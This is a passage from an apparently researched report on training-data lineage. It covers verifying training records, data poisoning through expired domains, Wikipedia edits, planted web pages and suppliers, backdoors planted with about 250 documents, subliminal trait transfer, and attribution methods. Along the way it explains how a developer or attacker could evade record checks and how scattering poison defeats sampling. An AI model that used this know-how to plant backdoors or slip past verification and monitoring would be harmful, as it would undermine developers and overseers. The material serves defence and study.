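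Attesting every stage of a large training run would be difficult, because the run may use thousands of chips for months and go through several stages. A single stage without attestation would leave a gap in the evidence. The inspector also has to trust the chips, but researchers have extracted secret keys from secure processors they had physical access to. A developer usually keeps its chips in its own building or a contractor's, so it may have the same access.

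### Testing the model against the list

An inspector can also look for traces of the listed data in the model itself, which requires no special chips. This approach began in 2021 with proof-of-learning, which was meant for disputes about who owned a model. The person claiming to have trained the model would produce checkpoints (copies saved during training), and a checker would repeat the training between some of them. Researchers soon found ways to fake the evidence. The scheme was also designed to stop only cheats who spent less on computing than honest training would cost, but a developer hiding data from a regulator might be willing to spend more.

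In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) address the case of a developer who might falsify the record. They call their goal proof-of-training-data. The developer hands over a "training transcript" containing the data, code, settings and checkpoints. In the main experiment, they trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 checkpoints, about one for every 490 million tokens.

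The verifier first recomputes the random seed, the number that determines the model's starting weights and the order of the documents. The developer has to derive this seed from the data:

seed = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the documents, ∘ means joining end to end, and r is a number the developer picks so it can train on the same data more than once. The verifier can do this step with only the documents' hashes. Changing one document changes the seed, which reshuffles all the data. This prevents a developer from training on forbidden data and then searching for a permitted dataset that would have produced the same model.

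Next, the verifier checks what the model remembers. A language model predicts text slightly better just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. Choi and colleagues measure this for a document d and a checkpoint W as

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d,

where loss is a score for how badly the model predicts the text. M should jump at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on d. The verifier can see this pattern by testing only 1% of the documents.

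The verifier also measures how far the weights moved between each pair of checkpoints, since an unusually large move is suspicious. It can then retrain a suspicious stretch from the earlier checkpoint, using the listed data, and compare the result with the later checkpoint. This comparison has to allow some tolerance because the hardware introduces small random differences.

The seed and memory checks cost about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. Retraining is extra, and repeating one of the 18 stretches would add more than 5%. These methods exposed several kinds of cheating in the GPT-2 experiments:

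| What the developer does | What gives it away |
|---|---|
| Joins the start of one run to the end of a secret one | The weights jump at the join, and the model doesn't remember the text from before it |
| Invents checkpoints by blending two real ones | The model's general performance looks normal, but it doesn't remember the text it supposedly just read |
| Skips some of the listed data | Too many listed documents leave no trace in the model, even when the developer skips only 5% |
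| Adds unlisted data | The weights move too far, and retraining gives a different result |

These checks are weakest at detecting unlisted data. The memory check can't detect it, because the verifier doesn't know which documents to test. Retraining did reveal a 5% addition to one stretch of the run when the extra data was computer code from GitHub, which is unlike the web text in the rest of the run. But the verifier has to retrain a stretch that contains added data. Almost any stretch will if the developer adds data throughout the run, but a modest amount added in only a few places may not move the weights enough to attract attention. A developer could also remove some listed text to make room for the unlisted text. This would hide the extra movement in the weights, but the record might then fail the test for skipped data.

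The smallest addition in the experiment, 5% of a stretch, was still large by an attacker's standards. It came to about 25 million tokens, or 25,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. Anthropic's researchers needed only 250 documents for a backdoor. At that length, 250 documents would make up about 0.05% of a stretch, or about one part in 60 million of a run of 15 trillion tokens. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect an inserted backdoor or a copyright violation. It is better suited to catching a developer that hides a whole collection, such as a large library of pirated books, than a saboteur who adds a few hundred web pages.

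The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because nobody knows in advance what data the model will generate. The verifier needs hardware that can repeat parts of the run, which would be a serious expense for a regulator inspecting a leading company. The memory effect got stronger in larger models, but the largest one Choi and colleagues describe testing had only a billion parameters, and the effect seemed weaker near the end of training. They present the work as an opening proposal and expect others to find new attacks.

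Their verifier also sees all the developer's secrets. They suggest running the checks on a sealed computer cluster that both sides trust. The developer would give the verifier only hashes beforehand and bring the data and weights to the cluster for the inspection.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement about secret information is true without revealing the information. In theory, a developer could use one to prove that a particular program, run on the dataset with a particular root, produced a particular model. The inspector wouldn't have to trust the developer or a chip maker, and would learn nothing about the data.

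*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes proving a full training run as "prohibitively expensive" for transformers, the type of model behind almost all chatbots. It uses a more limited proof, in which the developer commits to the finished model's weights and then proves how well the model predicts particular sequences of text. The computation needed doesn't depend on how long the training took. Producing the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and checking it took less than half a second.

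The 13-billion figure comes from timing the main operations in running a finished model on 512 tokens, not from proving how that model was trained. No one appears to have published a complete proof of training for a language model of commercial size.

A proof of this kind gives only weak evidence of lineage. If a model predicts a page suspiciously well, it may have trained on that page or on another source that quotes the same text. An inspector also can't choose test passages from a dataset that nobody knows about.

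Proofs about running a model have advanced further than proofs about training one. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, which lets a provider prove that a reply came from a model it had committed to earlier. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that FlashProve handled a model with 400 billion parameters at 110 tokens a second on a single H100 chip. The proofs add an overhead of 70 to 95 times, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

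FlashProve could close a loophole that the other methods leave open, although it doesn't cover training. A developer could show the inspector one model and serve customers another, which it had trained further on unlisted data. To catch this, the inspector could ask for proofs on a small sample of replies. The overhead would be bearable for a small sample but much harder to bear for a whole training run. OLMo 3's largest model cost about $2.75 million to train. If proving training had the same overhead, proving that run would cost roughly $190 million to $260 million, and Liang and colleagues' verdict suggests that the true figure would be higher.

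### Sending people to look

Bank validators and drug inspectors check records in person, and an AI inspector could borrow some of their methods.

The inspector might start by picking 1,000 manifest entries at random, asking for the archived copies and checking them against the root. The inspector could also check some of the data against an independent source. For a page from Common Crawl, the inspector could fetch Common Crawl's copy, run the developer's text extraction program on it and see whether the result matches the developer's copy. For data that the developer bought, the supplier should have its own record of the delivery.

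Finding data that is missing from the manifest takes more investigation. The inspector could check the storage system's logs to see which files the training computers read. Training time grows roughly with the amount of text, so the inspector could also compare the manifest's total with how long the chips ran. This comparison might reveal a trillion hidden tokens, but it would not reveal 250 hidden documents. Interviews may be more useful than either method, because someone has to load the secret data, and several colleagues may know about it. At Ranbaxy, a manager told the FDA about the invented data.

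To check that a training record is true, an inspector would need to be inside the company, and some outsiders now are. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. His pledge, quoted in Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), covers "not just completed AI models but training pipelines and processes" and cites bank supervisors as a precedent. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), frontier companies committed to opening up their training, evaluation and deployment.

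Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the six METR staff to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

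OpenAI's published scope does include training data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on their task, which includes "training and evaluation data". The individual agreements differ:

- Apollo Research gets "relevant training data" and records of changes made during training. It will use them to investigate whether training rewarded models for working against their developers.
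- METR gets the model's attempts at tasks in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, along with the monitoring records. It will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI missed.
- Goodfire will study the inside of models and help OpenAI to monitor and debug training runs.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists transcripts from training runs among the material it can see, but no training datasets.

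Assessors at OpenAI can use some training data as evidence about how models behave, but none of them has the stated job of checking whether a record of that data is true or complete.

Anthropic's position is less clear. Amodei's pledge is broad enough to cover training data, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators watching models "take shape in training", but acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what information they should see. METR's first big report from inside the company was about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, rather than training data. METR reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use for that report, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

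The people designing these arrangements don't seem to prioritize checking data records either. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that assessments cover at least the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls on those agents, and the alignment of the models. These are reasonable places to start, since a misbehaving agent inside the company is a more immediate danger than a wrong entry in a manifest.

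The terms of access would also limit what an assessor could do about a false record. Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned a secret dataset and OpenAI didn't confirm it, Apollo would need to find the files. But Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

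Outsiders also have to take much of the assessors' work on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. When a British parliamentary committee asked for the missing material, Anthropic refused because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A report on training data would probably need redactions at least as heavy, for the same reasons. A hash tree would help a little, because the assessor could publish its root and the number of entries checked, and a regulator could later confirm that the developer was still using the same list.

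Gyges argues that METR can't meaningfully check Anthropic, because it has too few staff, its people have social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. The last point matters most for training records. Bank and drug regulators can penalise a company for false records, but an assessor who found unlisted data at an AI company could only publish the finding, subject to redactions, and complain to the board. The European Commission can inspect and fine developers, so it is better placed to make them open their storage logs, if it can find enough people who can read them.

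## Would lineage records help detect poisoned data before training?

An accurate lineage record would stop some kinds of poisoning almost completely and do very little against others, depending mainly on how the bad data gets in. An attacker can alter data after someone has listed it, plant text on a public website, or sell bad data to the developer. A developer can also harm its own model by accident if it trains on text from another model whose flaws don't show in the text.

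### Data that changes after someone lists it

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses and image captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years later. If a website's domain name has expired by then, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how exposed ten such datasets were. For $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough lapsed domain names to control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. In a simulated attack on that dataset, 1,000 altered pictures made a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. The researchers also bought some lapsed domain names, served no pictures from them and counted the requests. Over six months, they logged more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have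 poisoned.

If the list includes a hash for each picture, anyone who downloads the pictures later can stop this attack by discarding those that don't match. But harmless changes also alter the hash, and websites often resize, crop or compress their pictures. Carlini and colleagues had an original copy of one dataset, Conceptual Captions, from 2018. Of its 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched. A developer who insisted on a match would have discarded 62% of the pictures still available, almost all of them probably harmless. A looser fingerprint that tolerates small changes would keep many of these, but an attacker can design a picture to fool it.

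A developer avoids most of this loss by keeping its own copy from the first download and checking the data against that copy instead of the live page. Archiving text is cheap. The loss mainly affects developers who download somebody else's old list for the first time, and the compilers of those lists often can't distribute copies because of cost, privacy or copyright.

Someone also has to check the hashes. Two of the older datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, already included them. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download programs for each dataset and found that only one per dataset could verify the hashes. After the researchers warned the maintainers, six datasets adopted image hashes. Three large datasets released after the warning had none.

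Good records also make it possible to search for past attacks. The researchers looked for websites that had changed both owners and pictures since being listed in the datasets. In Conceptual Captions they found one suspicious site, but it belonged to a domain name reseller and showed an advertisement in place of every picture. They found no attack in LAION-400M either, though its compilers hadn't saved the original pictures, so the comparison was rougher.

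The same protection works inside a company. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) proposed it as an alternative to using statistics to detect poisoned data. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes a version with signed steps and a hash tree, in which the training program does not load a dataset if its root hash is wrong. Hashing and signing can slow work on very large datasets, so *Sentry* (2025) moves the checks onto the graphics chips that do the training. *TAIBOM* (2025) adds that a file hash is not enough to investigate poisoning, because the developer also needs to know the order of a dataset's versions, which common formats for software parts lists record poorly.

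All of these methods protect data only from the moment somebody first hashes it.

### Text planted on the open web

An attacker who publishes a harmful page before the crawler arrives doesn't need to alter it afterwards, so the manifest's entry for the page is accurate. Similarly, a clinical trial log can accurately record the entry of a blood pressure reading that someone invented.

Lineage still helps if the website keeps its own history. Wikipedia regularly publishes full copies of its articles, and developers train on those copies. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but a bad edit made shortly before a copy is taken stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that an attacker could have got bad text into 6.5% of the English articles. The real figure would probably have been lower because Wikipedia blocks suspicious users.

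Wikipedia logs every edit and reversal, which makes a remedy possible. The researchers suggested holding each copy back for a day, then applying the corrections that trusted moderators had made in that time. They estimated that a one-day wait would catch 90% of the bad edits that moderators eventually reverse, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait. The log is useful here because people read the articles and object to the bad ones, and it lets a developer benefit from their work.

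Most of the web has no moderators and no public log of edits. Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody has a trusted copy of the general web to compare a crawl with, and that any list of trustworthy sites is ad hoc. A developer could still use provenance to favour established publishers over anonymous pages. This would make planting text harder, though many reputable sites let strangers post, and it would also remove much harmless writing. The malicious text that reached DeepSeek R1 was in public code repositories, which developers have good reasons to want.

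An attacker may need to plant as few as 250 documents, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 bad documents into the training data. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger phrase.

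The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no noticeable difference. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needed to poison a certain percentage of the data, which would have made large models harder to poison.

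A leading model or a subtler backdoor might require more than 250 documents, because gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach and the study's largest dataset had 260 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Apertus. Souly and colleagues also found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor. But a developer can't rely on later training to remove one. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports experiments in which backdoors from poisoned pretraining data survived fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on clean data.

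### Looking for 250 documents among 15 billion

Suppose a developer has 15 billion documents, 250 of which are bad, and examines a random sample of 15 million. That is one document in 1,000, so each bad document has a 99.9% chance of escaping the sample. The chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − 0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22, or 22%.

Looking at 15 million documents for ten seconds each would take about 42,000 hours, or a year's work for around 20 people. There would be roughly a one in five chance that the sample included at least one bad document, and the reader might not recognise it. Raising that chance to 95% would require a sample of about 180 million.

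Lineage lets the developer choose the sample differently. Suppose the documents come from 15 million websites, with an average of 1,000 each. The developer can examine one document from every site, which is the same amount of reading. The result depends on where the attacker put the bad documents:

| Where the 250 bad documents are | Random sample | One document from each site |
|---|---|---|
| On one site that contains nothing else | 22% | 100% |
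| On one site with 750 harmless documents | 22% | 25% |
| On 250 sites, one bad document among 1,000 on each | 22% | 22% |
| On one forum with a million posts | 22% | 0.025% |

Grouping by website is therefore a large improvement only if bad documents make up much of what the site contributes. It is no better than a random sample if the attacker has spread them thinly, and far worse if they are all on one huge forum. The developer could group the forum's posts by user account if its records include account names, but an attacker with 250 accounts would defeat that too.

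Grouping documents by source helps more once a reader has found a bad one, because if all 250 bad documents share a source, the developer can remove the other 249 too. If the attacker used 250 unrelated sites, finding one document doesn't help the developer find the rest. But the developer may not need to find them all. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 bad documents weren't enough to create a backdoor, so removing 150 of the 250 might have prevented it. A cautious attacker would therefore plant more than the minimum.

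Developers can also use lineage to decide which sources to check more closely. Searching a site that recently changed owner, or that first appeared a month ago and already supplies thousands of pages, makes more sense than searching one at random. Drug regulators similarly pick trial sites whose data looks odd. Choosing sources this way works best against attackers who don't know what the developer treats as suspicious.

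Sampling is much more effective for fine-tuning data because there is less of it. If 250 of OLMo 3's 2.1 million fine-tuning examples were bad, a random sample of 21,000 (1%) would have a 92% chance of including at least one. Reading the sample at ten seconds per example would take about 58 hours.

### Suppliers and insiders

A developer that buys fine-tuning data usually has a few suppliers and knows which examples came from each, so grouping by source is far more practical than it is for web data.

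In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017), Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues described what they believed was the first method that used provenance to filter out poisoned data. They grouped the training data by source, then trained the model with and without each source's data. If the model did better without a source, they discarded everything from it. Testing a whole group at once makes harm easier to detect, because a single bad example rarely changes a model enough to notice.

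Tests of the filter used small classifiers, with invented devices supplying the data. In one test, two of 12 devices were dishonest and supplied 200 of the 1,000 training examples. The poison cut the model's accuracy by about 20% on average. With 280 trusted examples to test the model on, the filter brought accuracy close to what a perfect filter would have achieved. With fewer than 120 trusted examples, it did no better than leaving the poison in.

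In a different test, the results depended heavily on how many devices were dishonest. Each device supplied 50 examples:

| Share of dishonest devices | No filter | Filter by source | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 83% | 93% |
| 20% | 62% | 73% | 93% |
| 30% | 50% | 73% | 93% |

The percentages are the models' accuracy at telling two classes apart, so 50% is no better than guessing. When only a few devices were dishonest, the filter did slightly more harm than good, probably because it also threw away honest data.

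This method would transfer poorly to a modern language model. It needs an extra round of training for every source, which is manageable for a dozen contractors but impractical for 15 million websites. A more serious problem is that it identifies poisoned data by a drop in accuracy. Baracaldo and colleagues were defending against attackers who wanted to make a model useless, whereas someone planting a backdoor wants the model to pass every ordinary test.

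The most direct recent test of a defence based on provenance avoids the second problem. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, assume that a developer has bought several datasets for the same task and knows which examples came from which supplier, but not which suppliers are honest. Their method has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each supplier's data.
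2. Have the copies jointly write new answers to all the suppliers' questions, one word or part of a word at a time, keeping what the copies agree on.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the new answers.

If all the suppliers teach the skill that the developer paid for, but one dishonest supplier also teaches something else, the second step should remove the extra behaviour even if the developer doesn't know what it is.

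The researchers first tried this with two invented suppliers. Both taught the model to end its answers with a joke, which represented the wanted skill, and each also taught it to begin with its own planted word. The final model kept the joke in 94% of its answers and used neither planted word in 320 attempts. In a more realistic test, four copies of a model learned to classify users' requests, and up to three of them also learned to give bad medical advice. The final model classified about 87% of requests correctly, compared with 66% before any fine-tuning, and gave bad advice in at most 5% of its medical answers.

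These are good results for a method that needs the record to show only the true supplier of each example. But they come from small models and invented suppliers. In the medical test, the copies that learned bad advice all learned it from the same examples, so the test provides little evidence about how separate companies' data would differ. The method also requires several datasets for the same task, and *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) objects that it doesn't stop a model from picking up a hidden trait from any one of them.

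The method depends on the suppliers being separate. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that one attacker posing as several suppliers could create the agreement the method relies on. The trial rules on contractors would help, because a developer that can inspect its suppliers has some chance of discovering that two of them are the same company, or that both buy from a third. Li and colleagues' work on public fine-tuning datasets suggests that such hidden overlap is common even when nobody is cheating.

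A dishonest employee of the developer is harder to guard against. Signed records would expose later tampering, but not an employee who chose bad data and signed for it in the normal way.

### When another model wrote the data

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pass a trait to another model through text that has nothing to do with the trait. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment, which works like this:

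1. The researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. Software deletes any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. The researchers fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

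A person who read all of the student's training data would see only numbers. Ordinary text can also carry traits. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a teacher model with a preference for a particular animal to reword existing text while keeping its meaning. Training on the reworded text increased student models' preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text was negative about it. Gisler and colleagues conclude that inspecting the content can't detect this. This preference is harmless, but they note that models in earlier experiments passed on misaligned behaviour in similar ways.

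Finding poisoned data before training is probably the strongest case for lineage records. If the manifest names the model that wrote each example, a developer who learns that one of those models is faulty can remove all of its output, even if nothing in the text looks wrong.

How much this matters in practice is disputed. Nief and colleagues found that the effect largely disappeared when they changed the student's standing instructions between training and testing. It also disappeared when they adjusted all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, a popular method that trains a small add-on to the model and takes less computation. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did see the effect after adjusting all the weights, but in a model with only 160 million parameters. Neither result establishes what would happen in a leading company's training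 run.

Researchers also disagree about which models can affect each other. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the original experiments found no effect when the teacher and student came from different base models. Tang and colleagues found a weak one. They compared each student with others trained on numbers from a model without the teacher's preference for a chosen animal. The student ended up with a stronger preference than every comparison student in 97% of runs when the teacher and student started as the same model, and in 14% when they had different architectures. In the runs where the student exceeded every comparison student, the chance of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points for the same model and 2.5 for different architectures.

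If these results hold for larger models, a record of which model generated a text would be useful even before anyone finds a fault in that model. A developer could check text from earlier versions of its own model most closely, since a hidden trait is most likely to carry over from those. Developers may be inclined to check this text least, because they know and trust their own models.

A lineage record has to include the instructions and settings of the model that generated the data, as well as its name and version. In the cat experiment, the teacher was an ordinary model that got its preference from its instructions, so a record with only its name and version would look normal. But a supplier that wanted to pass on a trait would leave out the instructions and settings.

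Tang and colleagues also found that testing a teacher can miss part of what it will pass on. They taught one set of teachers to like bears using documents that mentioned the preference at the end, and another set using documents that mentioned it at the start. Both sets liked bears about equally, but the first passed the preference on much more strongly. Tang and colleagues conclude that developers have to examine a teacher's training data as well as its behaviour to understand what it will pass on. This supports keeping the lineage of a generating model along with that of its text, but keeping the model's lineage is impossible when the model is closed.

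In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) agree that standard data checks would miss the hidden signal. But when they calculated how each example would shift a model's weights, they found that the shifts were measurably linked to the trait they had given the teacher model. If this works on other traits and larger models, developers might no longer have to rely on lineage to spot such data.

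### Compared with filters and tests of the finished model

Most developers already run content filters, which examine the text itself. Unlike lineage records, a filter can flag strange text on a page with a legitimate address. It can also scan all 15 billion documents, so detection doesn't depend on a poisoned document turning up in a sample.

Filters catch crude poison much more reliably than subtle poison. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that an AI model acting as a filter removed every example of a standard backdoor attack. But it removed less than 6% of the examples in a dataset that another model had subtly slanted, even after the researchers explained the attack to it. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) similarly concludes that most defences applied during training fail against poison that looks statistically normal.

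False alarms are the other weakness. Draganov and colleagues' filter also flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset. At that rate, it would flag about 1.2 billion harmless documents in a collection of 15 billion. A developer could discard everything flagged, which would make the model somewhat worse, but nobody could read it all to find the 250 poisoned documents.

Lineage records could make such a filter much more useful by showing which sites have unusually high flag rates. If the filter flags about 8% of the documents on a typical site but all 250 on another, the second site is worth investigating, even though no single document on it looks worse than a billion others. Central monitors in clinical trials find suspicious hospitals in a similar way. This works only if the filter flags poisoned documents at least slightly more often than ordinary text and the attacker hasn't scattered the poison across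 many sites.

Checking each delivery of data separately can also miss bad data whose effect depends on what it is mixed with. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that some bad data has almost no effect on a model trained on it alone but plants a backdoor when the developer mixes in clean data of the same kind. A developer should therefore test the mixture it intends to use as well as each part, and keep a record of what is in the mixture so that it knows when a change has made a test out of date.

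Tests of the finished model can catch harm from any source, but they come after the developer has paid for training, and they can easily miss a backdoor. When Draganov and colleagues directly questioned models with a planted bias, an AI judge flagged something suspicious every time, compared with 30% of the time for a clean model. The same questions were much less effective when the bias appeared only after a trigger.

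Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance with checks of whole datasets and of the finished model. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* similarly calls for developers to vet their sources and validate data continuously, and expects that they will also have to watch models' outputs for odd behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* argues that nobody can guarantee clean data, so monitoring what an AI agent does, and stopping harmful actions before they take effect, is the more practical defence. That seems right for text planted on the open web, where an accurate record and a clean-looking page are almost no evidence that the text is safe. Checking the hash of a downloaded dataset is still worthwhile, because it takes little effort and closes off one route for poisoning almost entirely.

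## Could lineage trace a model's bad behaviour back to its data?

Lineage can sometimes help trace a model's bad behaviour back to its data. A lineage record lists what went into the model, but a developer needs other evidence to work out which items caused a particular behaviour. That evidence can be good when the fault comes from one identifiable source of fine-tuning data. It is usually poor when the cause lies in pretraining or when many sources contributed.

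The ECB expects lineage to help a bank trace a data error to its source in good time. This works because a risk figure is calculated from known parts. To find an error in the bank's Calder Freight total, an analyst could check each loan and every step from the loan to the report.

A language model has no such list of parts, because all its training documents adjust the same weights, and the effect of each one depends on what the model has already learned. If a model calls a poisonous mushroom safe, all 15 billion documents contributed to that answer, most of them by teaching the model ordinary English. An investigator can use the manifest to confirm that a page from a foraging blog was among them. To find out whether the model would have given the same answer without that page, the investigator needs training data attribution, which tries to identify the examples responsible for a behaviour.

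### Searching for matching text

The simplest method is to search the training data for the model's own words. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that does this for AI2's OLMo 2 models, whose largest version trained on 3.2 billion documents. An index sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so the software can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. The tool handles each answer in four steps:

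1. It finds the longest passages that also appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the rarest of these, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each passage.
4. It ranks the documents by the distinctive words they share with the question and answer.

Matching an average answer to training documents takes about 4.5 seconds. The matched documents are often only loosely related to the answer. An AI judge gave the top document an average relevance score of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3. Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't mean the document caused the answer.

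Text search suits errors with distinctive wording, such as "vegetative electron microscopy" or "Jones Foods". It does worse when the wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below another method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked in the results. Text search would also fail to trace a love of cats that a model picked up from lists of numbers.

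If investigators know a backdoor's trigger phrase, though, a text search may be enough to find the documents that planted it. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor contained its trigger phrase. A developer with an archived copy of its training data could search for such a phrase, then look up each matching document's source in the manifest.

### Estimating which examples mattered

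Investigators can look for less obvious causes by estimating each example's influence, which is how much the behaviour would change if the developer removed that example and trained the model again. Nobody can retrain a model 15 billion times, so researchers estimate the change from the finished model. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, give the standard formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

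influence of d on φ = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(d)

Here d is the training example and φ is a measure of the behaviour, such as how harmful the model's answers are. ∇ℓ(d) describes how the model's error on the example would change if each weight moved slightly, and ∇φ describes the same for the behaviour. The influence is positive if training on the example moves the weights in a direction that increases the behaviour. H describes how the error on the whole training set curves as the weights move, which accounts for how much changing them would raise the error on the other data. H is far too large to compute for a model with billions of weights, so practical methods approximate it.

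These approximations do much better on easy tests than on realistic ones. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained a small model on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents contained each fact. When each fact appeared in one document, the TRAK method found about 90% of the right documents and the EK-FAC method found 70%. When each fact appeared in 50 differently worded documents, TRAK found less than 10% and EK-FAC 45%. The second result is more relevant because real facts often appear on many pages. Keyword search did well throughout, but only because the invented facts used distinctive words.

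Yu and colleagues found two causes. The methods average their scores over a whole document, although only a few words in it state the fact. They also barely count words that the model predicts confidently, because the usual measure of error scales each word's effect by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word. At p = 0.99, the word's effect is cut to a hundredth. Correcting both problems raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

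The most convincing test of an estimate is to remove the suspected data, retrain and see what changes. *DATE-LM* (2025) did this with planted false facts, such as examples that replaced Italy with Canada. Removing the ten top-ranked examples for each subject made the retrained model repeat the false facts less often. However, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that several recent studies of language models found only a weak match between estimated influence and the real effect of removing data.

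Behaviours are harder to trace than facts because often no single sentence in the data states them. In one of the best results so far, Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studied a fault that nobody had planted. During preference training, a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 had learned to comply with some harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The paper compared the model's internal activity for harmful answers and refusals, then ranked the 378,000 preference pairs by how strongly each favoured the harmful direction. Removing the top 30,000 and retraining cut the harmful behaviour by 63%. Many of the top pairs seemed to be mislabelled, with the harmful answer marked as the better one.

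The remedy worked better when Goodfire used a simple piece of lineage, a record of which model wrote each answer. Twenty models had written the answers in that dataset, and removing the data from the four worst cut the harmful behaviour by 84%. This may have removed more data than the first method did, so it isn't a fair comparison. But it shows how a developer can use such a record to turn thousands of uncertain scores into a decision about four sources.

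Comparing internal activity also avoids a weakness of the influence formula. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) explains that one example's effect is spread so thinly over the weights that noise can hide it. The comparison is also cheaper. Ranking all the pairs cost Goodfire about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for a method based on changes to the weights and $500 for an AI judge. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples with a similar shortcut and 1,161 seconds with the full influence formula. At those speeds, the same equipment would take about 27 years to score 15 billion documents with the shortcut, or 550 years with the formula. A large company could divide this work among thousands of machines, but it would save a lot of computing time by first using lineage to narrow the search to a few suspicious sources.

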